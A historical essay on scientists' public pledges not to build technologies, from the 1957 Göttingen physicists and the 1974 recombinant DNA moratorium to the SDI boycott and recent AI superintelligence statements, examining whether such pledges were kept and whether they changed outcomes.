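# What Happened After Scientists Pledged Not to Build a Technology

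## What a pledge not to build promises, and how its effects can be traced

A pledge of abstention is a public promise by named people or organisations not to help build a particular technology. Scientists and engineers have made such promises about nuclear weapons, missile defence, risky biological research, weapons that pick their own targets and, most recently, very powerful AI.

One of the best known pledges comes from West Germany. On 5 April 1957 the chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, described tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, as "especially harmless weapons". According to the University of Göttingen's *The "Göttingen Manifesto"*, the remark came after months of argument over whether the new West German army should have them. A week later eighteen nuclear physicists, among them Otto Hahn, Max Born and Werner Heisenberg, answered with a public declaration.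 They wrote that a tactical bomb destroys about as much as the Hiroshima bomb did, and that West Germany would do best to give up nuclear weapons of every kind. In the University of Göttingen's English text, *The Manifesto*, they added that none of them would be willing to work on making, testing or using such weapons, though they wanted to go on working on peaceful nuclear energy.

West Germany never built an atomic bomb. It is much harder to tell whether the eighteen scientists' pledge contributed to that than whether they kept it, and the same is true of every later pledge.

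### Forms of refusal

The Göttingen physicists each made a personal promise that covered only their own work, with no end date and no conditions.

A moratorium is a halt that is meant to last until some condition holds. The model is a July 1974 letter to *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in which Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two types of experiment with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) until researchers had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to keep the molecules from spreading. The signatories may well be the ones who decide when the condition has been met. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers paused work that could make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily among mammals, at first for 60 days. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance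 Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, recounts that the pause lasted a year, until the same 39 and one new signatory declared it over, so researchers who then resumed the experiments did not break the pledge.

In a boycott, people jointly refuse to deal with a funder, institution or publisher in order to change what it does. In 1985 and 1986 thousands of American academics pledged "neither to solicit nor accept" money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's space-based missile defence programme, known as Star Wars. The signatories withheld prestige at least as much as labour. They wrote in the pledge, which the American Physical Society has published, that a researcher who took the money would lend a university's name to a dubious programme when its backers wanted prestigious institutions involved to impress Congress.

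A conditional pledge binds only once enough others have made it, as in "I will stop if eight of the ten leading laboratories stop." The condition addresses the worry that if one scientist refuses, someone else will do the work (known as replaceability), but signatories give up nothing until the threshold is met. None of the pledges in the table below has this form.

Employers also announce principles of their own. *About the LAWS Pledge* (Conn, 2018) quotes the company Lucid as promising not to allow any AI technology it creates to be used for weaponry. Such a principle applies to employees who never signed anything, but the managers who wrote it can change it.

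The last form is a call for a law, which commits its signatories to nothing themselves. The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the statement, lists researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among those who signed. They could keep training stronger models without breaking the pledge, so nobody can check them for compliance. That need not be hypocrisy, since a person can want a rule for everybody and see no point in stopping alone. The same is true of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asked governments to agree on limits for AI by the end of 2026, and of *The Pro-Human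 AI Declaration* (2026), a long list of things that governments and companies should do or forbid.

A pledge can combine a promise about the signatories' own conduct with a call for government action. The 2018 pledge on lethal autonomous weapons concerned weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. Its signatories promised to stay out of developing, manufacturing, trading and using them, and in the same text called on governments to legislate.

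| Date | Technology | Signatories | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1957 | Nuclear weapons (West Germany) | 18 physicists | Personal promise, with advice to the government |
| July 1974 | Two types of recombinant DNA experiment | 11 biologists | Moratorium |
| 1985–86 | SDI missile defence (United States) | 6,500 academics by May 1986 | Boycott |
| 1986 | SDI missile defence (Britain) | 545 scientists by early November | Boycott |
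| 1989 | Chemical and biological weapons | More than 800 US scientists by October | Personal promise |
| January 2012 | More transmissible H5N1 bird flu | 39 researchers | Moratorium |
| July 2018 | Lethal autonomous weapons | 2,400 people, over 160 organisations | Personal promise and call for a law |
| September 2025 | AI "red lines" | Over 300 prominent figures, over 90 organisations | Call for an international agreement |
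| October 2025 | Superintelligence | 71,390 or 134,015 (see below) | Call for a law |
| March 2026 | Superintelligence and other AI | 908 people, 313 organisations | Call for a law |

Signature totals are less reliable than they look. The superintelligence statement's site shows 71,390 names, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the Future of Life Institute shows 134,015 for the same statement in its list of open letters. Even for the short list of names on the bird flu pause, Epstein gives 39 authors in his text and 37 in his table.

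### Four questions to ask of any pledge

1. Who signed, and who did not?
2. Did the signatories keep to the words?
3. Did somebody build the technology anyway?
4. Did the pledge change anything that would not have changed without it?

A count of signatures means little unless we know how many people could have signed and how many of them mattered to the technology. For the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI, or "Star Wars"), some of the shares who signed were reported. *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research*, in Physics Today, gives the British organisers' figure of 545 signatures from the 1,051 scientists in the departments they had reached. That is just over half, but it covers only departments where somebody had circulated the pledge. The American organisers claimed majorities in 59 physics "research departments", a category that Physics Today noted they had defined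 themselves.

Compliance with a pledge means acting within its wording, so a signatory can comply while defeating its understood purpose. The Star Wars pledge concerned a source of money, and a physicist who did the same laser research on a Navy grant would have complied. The biologists and chemists who signed the 1989 pledge promised not to engage "knowingly" in work that would further chemical or biological weapons, which leaves a loophole for signatories who choose not to find out what a grant is for.

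The third question, whether the technology exists yet, is sometimes easy to answer, but people can argue over it for years when the technology is a vaguely defined weapon.

The last question is about the pledge's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the pledge, which nobody can observe. The scientists would not necessarily have carried on without it. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* reports that Ron Fouchier, who led one of the two bird flu experiments behind the 2012 pause, admitted when it began that he and the other initiators had worried about a government move to stop such research. If the likely alternative to a voluntary pause was a compulsory one, the pause may have protected the research as much as it restrained it.

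### Keeping a promise and changing an outcome

A pledge can be widely kept and still have little effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose a government wants a new weapon that takes 100 engineer-years to build, and fifty engineers in the country have the skills. Without a pledge, 20 of them would take the work and 30 would turn it down, so the weapon would be ready in five years.

Now suppose 25 engineers sign a pledge not to work on the weapon, but all of them are among the 30 who would have turned the job down anyway. All 25 keep their promise, and the government still hires the 20 engineers it needs and gets its weapon in five years, just as it would have without the pledge.

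The result is different if 15 of the 25 signatories are people who would have taken the job. Eleven of them accept the offer anyway and four stay away, so the project has 16 engineers instead of 20. If nobody can replace the missing four, the weapon takes six and a quarter years to build, which is 15 months longer than with a full team. The earlier pledge, which everyone kept, caused no delay. A reporter counting broken promises would still call this second pledge a fiasco, because nearly half the signatories broke it.

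States tend to sign treaties they can keep without much trouble, so high compliance doesn't show that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this argument in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replying to political scientists who had drawn that conclusion after finding that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement. They compared this reasoning to that of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt her district's orchestras. She counts the wrong notes at fifteen concerts at home and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds few in either place, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She hasn't checked whether her own orchestras have switched to easier pieces.

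On this view, an agreement should be judged by what Downs and his co-authors called the depth of cooperation, which is how far it makes the parties depart from what they would have done without it. As a baseline, they proposed either the state of affairs at signing or the earlier trend carried forward, and admitted that both were crude. They also used a simple model to show why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. In the model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. Each gains by cheating while the other complies, and as the cuts get deeper, that gain grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. With their numbers, a 5 per cent cut holds if each side answers cheating with two periods of retaliation, but even a threat to retaliate forever supports a cut of only about 37 per cent.

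Applied to scientists, the tariff model suggests that a pledge everybody keeps, with no penalty for breaking it, may have required very little. This inference is weaker for people than for states, because people sometimes keep promises that go against their interests out of conscience, which the model doesn't include.

### Who signs

In the invented example, the pledge's effect depended on which engineers signed it. The people who sign may be the ones who would never have done the work, a problem of selection among signatories.

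Comparing signatories with everyone else can mislead a careful observer about what a pledge did. In the case where the pledge had no effect, none of the 25 signatories joined the project and 20 of the other 25 engineers did, so the pledge seems to have cut participation by 80 percentage points. In the case where the pledge did cause a delay, 11 of the 25 signatories joined and 5 of the 25 others did, so signing seems to have made people more than twice as likely to build the weapon. Both comparisons mix the effect of the promise with a difference between the groups that existed before anyone signed.

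Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tried to separate a treaty's effect on its members' behavior from its tendency to attract states already willing to comply. She studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's agreement, under which members undertake not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Earlier work had found that states that accepted the article behaved differently from those that did not. Once von Stein's statistical method allowed for the unobserved reasons that lead a state to sign, she found that the commitment itself had little effect. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, disputed her estimator. They also argued that a commitment can screen and constrain at once, so evidence that willing states sign first does not show that signing leaves their behavior unchanged. This argument holds whichever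 side has the better statistics.

The Star Wars boycott prompted the same dispute, with fewer statistics. The organisers emphasised the quality of the signatories, who included 57 per cent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. James Ionson, chief scientist of the Pentagon office that ran the programme, replied that the vast majority of signatories worked in fields with no bearing on it. A spokesman said the office had received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund a tenth of them. Ionson had an interest in playing down the boycott, but neither side knew how many signatories would otherwise have applied for the money, which would have settled the dispute.

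Signing can also bring rewards unrelated to the technology. In *Protest of the physicists*, Lorenz (2011) concluded that moral responsibility was only one of several motives at Göttingen, alongside strategy and science policy, and that all eighteen signatories gained prominence and reputation.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Case histories can establish who refused, what the government did next, and whether officials had the refusal in mind when they did it. They can't show what would have happened without the refusal, so any claim about that is a judgement. Counts of how many signatories kept their word measure only compliance, and they tend to miss people who broke their pledge quietly. Public records such as contracts and company announcements can reveal some of these people, but not those doing classified work.

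Comparing two protests at the same company, such as those by Google employees against military work in 2018 and 2026, holds many things constant. Still, more than one thing changed in the eight years between them, and two cases cannot show which change mattered. Surveys can include people who never signed, but they rely on what respondents say they would do. Only experiments deal with selection directly, because the researcher randomly assigns who gets to make a promise, so the two groups start out alike. However, the stakes in a laboratory are usually a few dollars, while a weapons scientist risks a career. Theory can identify the conditions under which refusal would stop a technology, but not whether those conditions hold. The text of a funder's rule or a contract shows the penalty for a breach, but not whether anybody was tempted to commit one.

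Researchers study the famous pledges, which distorts the evidence about what pledges achieve, because a pledge that forty people signed and forgot leaves little record. The most common example is the 1974 halt on recombinant DNA research, and it is unusually favorable. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, "universally observed".

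Participants also write much of the history. *Once More Into the Breach* (Mian, Prager and von Hippel, 2021) is by physicists who campaign against nuclear weapons. They acknowledge that their predecessors' wartime efforts to change American nuclear policy all failed. The successes they claim include the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere but underground, the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences, and renewed pressure in Congress for the complete test ban agreed in 1996. They say that for the 1963 and 1972 treaties, scientists supplied technical arguments to a public that was already alarmed. For the complete ban, American and Soviet scientists together demonstrated in the 1980s how to monitor a halt in Soviet testing from inside the country. None of these accounts involves scientists refusing to work, and the paper mentions the Star Wars pledge in only one sentence, without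 reporting a result.

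## Case histories: physicists and nuclear weapons

### Rotblat leaves the Manhattan Project

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, on moral grounds and went back to Britain. He told almost nobody why. He had helped start Britain's bomb programme and moved with it to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the American weapons. Like other refugees from Europe, he feared that Germany would get the bomb first. *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024) describes how that reason for working on the bomb disappeared in 1944, when American intelligence concluded that Germany had never had a serious bomb project. Rotblat also remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, telling a dinner party that the bomb's new purpose was to "subdue" the Soviet Union.

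*Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* (Gronlund, 2023) places Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project after Germany's defeat, but *Taking a Stand* (Nickerson, 2013) gives the correct year, 1944. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed everyone else's original reason for working on the bomb, but nobody followed him.

Joseph Rotblat's colleagues could hardly have followed his example, because they didn't know his real reason for leaving the Manhattan Project. In a memoir published in 1985, he recalled that security officers suspected him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union, and that he agreed to say only that he was leaving because his wife was still in Poland. The project tested its first bomb in July 1945, and there is no sign that his absence slowed it. The scientists who objected to using the bomb on Japan stayed in their jobs and wrote to the government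 instead. On 17 July 1945, the day after the test, Leo Szilard and 68 others at the project's Chicago laboratory petitioned President Truman, without success.

Rotblat had far more influence after he left Los Alamos. He turned to medical uses of radiation, and in 1954 he began studying the fallout from American hydrogen bomb tests. According to Gronlund, Rotblat's calculations showed that the United States had greatly understated the radioactivity, and press coverage of them added to public anger. He could have done this without having left Los Alamos, though leaving did free him to speak.

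### Wiener withholds a report

During the war, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked out how to predict an aircraft's path so that gunners could aim ahead of it. In late 1946 an engineer working on guided missiles at Boeing asked him for a copy of his report on this work. Wiener turned him down and let *The Atlantic Monthly* print his letter of refusal in January 1947, under the title *A Scientist Rebels*. He wrote that he did not expect to publish any future work that might "do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

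Wiener also pointed out in the letter that the report belonged to a government body and that the engineer was free to ask for it there. So he knew his refusal would not keep the information from Boeing. He was setting an example and arguing that a scientist who hands over information shares responsibility for its use.

Norbert Wiener kept the personal part of his pledge. He withdrew from a Harvard computing conference that the Navy was helping to sponsor and, according to his biographers, took no more military money. His promise not to publish work that militarists could misuse was harder to keep, because a general method has many uses. His wartime report came out in 1949 as an ordinary book that any missile engineer could buy, and the United States built its guided missiles.

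### Bethe and the hydrogen bomb

On 31 January 1950 President Truman announced that the United States would continue work on the hydrogen bomb, a weapon about a thousand times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. His scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, had recommended against developing it. Four days after the announcement, twelve physicists at a meeting of the American Physical Society in New York issued a statement calling the bomb a means of exterminating whole populations. They said that no nation had the right to use it and asked the United States to declare that it would never use it first, but the government made no such declaration.

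The signatories made no promise about their own work, though people sometimes remember this statement as a refusal to build the bomb. One of them was Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. He had separately turned down an invitation to work on the bomb from Edward Teller, its main advocate, in the autumn of 1949. The Korean War began in June 1950, and early in 1951 Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked workable. Bethe went back to Los Alamos for much of 1952 to work on it, and the United States tested the design that November.

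Bethe later said that someone else would have done the work if he hadn't, and that he might be able to argue for disarmament from inside the laboratory. He said this had seemed logical, but that he sometimes wished he were "a more consistent idealist".

Teller and Bethe disagreed bitterly over whether physicists' reluctance had delayed the hydrogen bomb. Teller maintained that it had delayed the programme by years, because leading theorists stayed away and others followed Oppenheimer's lead. Bethe answered in an essay written in 1954 but not published until 1982. He argued that the early design was wrong, that more people would not have fixed it, and that the work went quickly once there was a sound idea. If Bethe was right, refusals before 1951 caused little delay. He ended his own refusal at about the time his work became most useful.

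### The Göttingen declaration

The eighteen German physicists of 1957 first made their refusal in private. Franz Josef Strauß, who became West Germany's defence minister in October 1956, had indicated to physicists on a government advisory panel that he wanted nuclear weapons for the country. In November they wrote to him. Kollert (2000) reproduces the letter, in which they told Strauß that none of them would be willing to work on producing a German atomic weapon, and that they could not keep silent in public if any government meant to buy or make such weapons. They offered to keep the approach confidential if he gave them a binding assurance that their worries were groundless.

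Strauß received them in January 1957, shouted at them and threatened them with the law on treason. He said the government also rejected a purely national nuclear force, but he wanted a large nuclear build-up in Europe for NATO, which West Germany had joined in 1955. Several of the physicists thought the letter had been enough, but Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who had been planning a public statement with Heisenberg, disagreed. When Adenauer played down tactical nuclear weapons at his press conference in April, von Weizsäcker, by his own account, smiled and thought he would now get his declaration. Lorenz (2011), in *Protest der Physiker*, doubts that the group would have agreed on a text without that provocation.

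The promise is a single sentence, which says in translation that none of the signatories "would be prepared to take part in any way" in "the manufacture, the testing or the use of atomic weapons". The verb is conditional because, as three of the signatories explained afterwards, the government had not asked them to build anything and they were refusing work that might come later. The Spectator's *Adenauer and the Gottingen Veto* (1957), written within a week of the promise, described the sentence as a hint that they would not cooperate.

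The signatories were the people a bomb project would have needed. Hahn had discovered nuclear fission with Fritz Straßmann, who also signed. Others ran the main institutes and taught the next generation; in their letter to Strauß they had said that they could not take responsibility for steering their students towards such a purpose. According to Lorenz, all but two had worked during the war in the "uranium club", the German army's research programme on nuclear fission. Kant (2002), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, puts the number of scientists in the programme at little more than seventy to a hundred. He concludes that they worked mainly towards a reactor but must have seen that a bomb was a possible result. Lorenz reports one interpretation that some of the signatories did not want to be suspected again of helping Germany get a bomb.

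The government first attacked the declaration, which Strauß called a reckless experiment and a service to communism. But newspapers that usually backed the government praised the physicists, and Adenauer faced an election in September. On 17 April he invited five of them to his office, spoke to them for three-quarters of an hour, had two generals explain the military balance using a world map, and gave them lunch. His press chief then produced a draft joint statement that he had ready. Strauß turned pale with anger when the physicists got some changes made to it.

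In the final text, the government said it would still not produce its own nuclear weapons and therefore had no reason to approach German scientists about developing them. Both sides called for general, controlled disarmament. The text no longer included the physicists' main advice, that West Germany should give up nuclear weapons of every kind. The press chief told reporters that the army would not get nuclear weapons for the next 18 to 24 months, but that Germany would have to reckon with them if other countries' armies got them.

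Adenauer's party also had the support of a physicist, Pascual Jordan, who had helped Born and Heisenberg found quantum mechanics in the 1920s. In a pamphlet with a print run of 100,000, Jordan attacked the declaration as a call to collective suicide. The party gave him a promising place on its list of candidates. In September Adenauer won 50.2 per cent of the vote, and Jordan sat in parliament for four years without making a speech.

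### What the eighteen did next

No signatory appears to have worked on nuclear weapons after 1957. This is weak evidence that the promise restrained them, because West Germany had no bomb project to recruit them for.

Many signatories of the 1957 Göttingen declaration worked actively on civil nuclear power, which the declaration had promised to support "by all means". Karl Wirtz led a reactor institute at the new research centre in Karlsruhe, and Heinz Maier-Leibnitz ran the research reactor near Munich. They played down the dangers of nuclear power. Straßmann told an interviewer in 1958 that reactors were not at all dangerous, and Heisenberg compared the difference between a reactor and a bomb factory to that between making penicillin and making poison gas.

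Otto Haxel, one of the eighteen, had publicly taken a different view in 1952. He said that every uranium power station was inevitably a factory for nuclear explosives, because it produces plutonium, and that no government in a crisis would leave that plutonium alone. If Haxel was right, the physicists were refusing the last step of a bomb programme while helping with several of the earlier ones. Lorenz argues this forcefully, and calls the distinction between the military and the peaceful atom partly self-interested, since it protected the physicists' own field. The signatories could reply that a country can want electricity without wanting a bomb. Still, their work left West Germany closer to being able to build a bomb than it would otherwise have been.

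Most of the Göttingen Eighteen helped found the Federation of German Scientists (VDW, from its German name) in 1959, which still comments on nuclear policy. They disagreed about campaigning. In 1958 Born signed the appeal of the mass movement against nuclear arms, but Hahn refused because he thought the movement was too close to the Social Democrats.

### Why West Germany stayed without a bomb

In 1954, before the physicists spoke, Adenauer promised his Western allies that West Germany would not manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, and the allies let it rearm and join NATO. The promise did not stop West Germany from owning such weapons or helping to make them abroad.

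According to Lorenz, Adenauer's government continued secret talks with France and Italy about producing a bomb together through 1957, and the talks became official at the end of the year, some months after the government's assurance to the physicists. Charles de Gaulle ended them after he returned to power in France in the summer of 1958. The United States would not accept an independent German nuclear force. It offered a "two-key" arrangement, under which German units had the rockets and American forces kept the warheads, so neither could fire without the other. In March 1958 Adenauer's majority in parliament voted to equip the army with "the most modern weapons". By 1963 the army had nuclear-capable rockets with a range of about 40 kilometres, the kind of weapon that had provoked the declaration.

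West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and ratified it in 1975, committing itself not to acquire nuclear weapons. A 1990 treaty that settled the terms of German reunification repeated that commitment for the united country. VDW (2024), a statement on scientific responsibility and nuclear weapons, links the 1990 treaty to what the eighteen had demanded.

Lorenz gives the declaration almost no credit for West Germany going without a bomb. He thinks it influenced government policy for a few months at most, and that West Germany had no bomb because its allies would not let it have one. The sequence of events supports him. Adenauer kept negotiating with France and Italy over a joint weapons project, which he would not have done if the physicists had changed his mind. Their refusal also did not bind French scientists, who could have done much of the design work for that project.

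Von Weizsäcker made a more modest claim that is harder to dismiss. He said the declaration created an atmosphere in which nobody could seriously consider a national bomb. The government did have to state publicly that it would not make one, and the declaration helped set off the large protest movement of 1958. This may have made a German bomb politically harder to pursue, but the allies never dropped their veto. The veto therefore seems to have decided the matter, though the physicists' opposition might have mattered if the allies had wavered.

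### Pugwash and advice instead of abstention

A different approach began in January 1955, two years before Göttingen, when Max Born wrote to the philosopher Bertrand Russell to suggest a statement by Nobel laureates about the hydrogen bomb. Russell drafted one, Albert Einstein endorsed it shortly before he died, and Russell released it in July 1955. Ten of its eleven signatories held a Nobel Prize or later won one. Nickerson, who worked through Russell's correspondence, notes that Russell forgot to put Born's name on the published version. She also identifies scientists who declined to sign, including Niels Bohr, Wolfgang Pauli and Otto Hahn. Hahn did sign the Göttingen declaration two years later, promising to refuse work on nuclear weapons.

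The Russell–Einstein manifesto asked governments to find peaceful ways to settle their disputes and asked scientists to meet, but its signatories did not pledge to refrain from building nuclear weapons. They warned that agreements not to use hydrogen bombs would not hold once a war had begun.

The meeting took place in July 1957 at Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia, where 22 scientists from ten countries stayed as guests of the industrialist Cyrus Eaton. In their closing text, published in Thinkers Lodge's *Statement of International Meeting*, they noted that stockpiles had grown in the two years since the manifesto. The Pugwash conferences continued, with Rotblat as secretary general until 1973. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) lists the aims set at the first meeting: to influence governments, keep scientists on both sides in contact,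 and educate the public.

Participants came as individuals and did not have to give up weapons work. Requiring them to do so would have excluded some of the people with the best access to governments. Richard Garwin, for example, helped develop the hydrogen bomb and later became one of the most effective critics of missile defence.

Pugwash gets most credit for the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. American scientists believed that such defences would drive the other side to build more missiles. Their Soviet colleagues at first disagreed, because defending a country seemed plainly good. The Americans made their case at Pugwash meetings in the mid-1960s and in a smaller Soviet-American study group that grew out of them. Garwin and Bethe made similar arguments in *Scientific American* in 1968, explaining how cheap decoys could defeat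 the interceptors. According to von Hippel, Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, credited the treaty to these informal talks in a report he drafted shortly before he died in 1972. Millionshchikov's report is useful evidence because it comes from the side that changed its mind, though he had led the Soviet half of the study group.

The United States agreed to limit missile defenses in large part for reasons other than the scientists' efforts. The army planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of big cities, and residents protested. The Senate approved the first two sites only because the vice president broke a tie, and Nixon decided to trade the system away in negotiations.

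Claims about other agreements are broader and have less evidence behind them. Gronlund, who helped to organise the 1980s boycott of missile-defence money, writes that Pugwash laid the groundwork for the 1963 treaty that confined nuclear tests underground. In his account of that treaty, von Hippel emphasises public alarm about fallout, a petition that the chemist Linus Pauling took to 11,000 scientists, and the Cuban Missile Crisis. He also writes that the physicist Andrei Sakharov, then working in the Soviet weapons programme, advised Nikita Khrushchev in 1961 that most of the planned large tests were unnecessary. Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov, and the tests went ahead, though he signed the treaty two years later.

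According to Kraft and her co-authors, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista wrote the only in-depth study of Pugwash's role in Soviet policy. Evangelista concludes that Pugwash played a part in the ABM Treaty and in the 1987 treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles. Von Hippel also cites Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, who traced the "new thinking" of Mikhail Gorbachev's circle in the late 1980s to lines in the Russell–Einstein manifesto.

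Critics have argued that Western scientists at such meetings served Soviet foreign policy without knowing it. Pugwash's organisers worried about this too, and stopped accepting Eaton's money because the American public had come to see him as pro-Soviet. Kraft and colleagues think Pugwash probably shaped the climate in which governments made policy and may have influenced some decisions directly. They add that this is hard to establish, since the meetings were informal and many of the relevant government papers remain secret.

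### Appeals to weapons scientists after the Cold War

In 1995, for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, Hans Bethe, then 89, called on scientists in all countries to "cease and desist" from creating, developing, improving and manufacturing further nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. In the 1950 statement, he had addressed only how governments should use the bomb.

Bethe's appeal was easier to make because the United States had stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992 and its laboratories were turning to maintaining the warheads they already had. The appeal did not cover maintenance, so many weapons scientists could have agreed with it and continued their work. Bethe collected no signatures, and no wave of resignations followed.

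Four American campaign groups launched a pledge to renounce weapons of mass destruction on 16 February 2001. Los Alamos Study Group's *Why We Are Launching This Pledge Campaign* contains its wording. Signatories promise not to work on any stage of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, from the first designs through maintenance to firing, or on their delivery systems. They also renounce research that they have "reason to believe" others will use for those purposes. This closes the loophole left by the word "knowingly" in the 1989 pledge on chemical and biological weapons.

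The sponsors argued that tens of thousands of scientists and engineers kept the American arsenal going, and that each of them supported it whatever they privately thought. At the launch, Julian Borrill, an astrophysicist on the board of one of the groups, argued more hopefully that scientists make these weapons possible and could make them impossible, which would be true if nearly all of them refused.

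Disarmament Diplomacy's *Scientists' and Engineers' Anti-WMD Pledge* (2001) lists four initial signatories: Rotblat, by then 92; Charles Schwartz, an emeritus professor at Berkeley; Zia Mian, a researcher at Princeton; and Andreas Toupadakis, a former staff scientist at the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories. None of the four was doing weapons work when he signed. Toupadakis had given up his job at Livermore over nuclear weapons, but he did so in early 2000, a year before the pledge existed.

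The sponsors handed out the pledge at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, where students and academics were easier to reach than weapons designers. Their online form has fields for name, employer and discipline, and shows no running total of signatures. No published count has surfaced, nor has any resignation from a weapons laboratory that was attributed to the pledge.

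## Case histories: biologists' moratoria and weapons pledges

Most physicists who publicly refused to work on nuclear weapons set no end date for their refusal. Biologists have more often asked one another to pause work, usually in fields where nearly everyone expected it to resume.

### Recombinant DNA

Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, gave up one of his own experiments before he asked other scientists to do the same. He had planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. In June 1971 his graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Robert Pollack, who taught there, telephoned Berg to try to talk him out of it. Berg postponed the experiment because he could not be certain that his staff would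 be safe.

Two years later Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had a much easier way to do such work, using plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy as they divide. Other laboratories wrote to ask for the plasmids. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some wanted them for the type of tumour virus experiment Berg had given up, and he was "really shocked".

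The National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee, which published its letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in July 1974. Berg and his ten co-signatories asked for a halt to two types of experiment. One was building plasmids that might give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance new to them. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The signatories asked colleagues only to think carefully before splicing in other animal DNA, so much recombinant DNA research could continue. They acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". To provide a way out of the halt, they asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

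Cohen and Boyer both signed the letter, as did Ronald Davis and David Hogness, whose own unpublished gene-splicing results it cites. They would probably have gone on to do more of this work, so unlike many signatories of such pledges, they had something to give up.

About 150 people attended the meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Sixteen were reporters, who agreed to publish nothing until it was over. The scientists decided, though not unanimously, to resume the work under strict precautions, and on the day they finished an NIH committee adopted their draft as interim rules for federally funded research. The voluntary halt had lasted seven months. The full NIH guidelines followed in July 1976. They matched each kind of experiment to a level of laboratory security and to bacteria weakened so that they could hardly survive outside the lab.

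In 1997, when a US bioethics commission was considering a moratorium on human cloning, the physician and policy researcher Robert Cook-Deegan looked for breaches of the voluntary 1974 halt. He wrote in *Do Research Moratoria Work* that he knew of none. Nobody was inspecting laboratories in 1974, so a secret breach is possible. But few laboratories could do the work, and their rivals had good reason to expose anyone who cheated.

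The known breaches came later, under the NIH rules. Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at UCSF, cloned the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that the NIH committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. Cook-Deegan thinks that Ullrich did not at first understand the difference between approval and certification. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified plasmid. In May his laboratory's directors announced the result without mentioning the breach, which *Science* exposed in September. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reports that other scientists were asking how the group had finished so quickly, since a Harvard team was taking considerably longer over similar experiments. The university and the NIH investigated but imposed no penalty. The uncertified plasmid turned out to be safer than the alternatives.

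In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, deliberately broke the rules by putting recombinant DNA into two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, who had thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease. His more serious offence was against the rules protecting human subjects. He had to resign as head of his department, lost several grants, and for three years had to attach the investigators' report to certain grant applications.

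The halt did not stop commercial development. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the halt, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976, three months before the NIH issued its guidelines. The National Academies' *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) describes how Genentech, then a small firm with no income, made human insulin before the university laboratories did. The insulin became the technology's first commercial health product.

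Twenty years later, Berg (1995) wrote that scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. The halt therefore probably prevented no accident. Its political benefits to the scientists are clearer. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills to regulate the research from 1977 on, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a temporary ban. None of the bills passed, and the NIH guidelines, which scientists had largely written, remained the main control.

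### The pledge against biological weapons research

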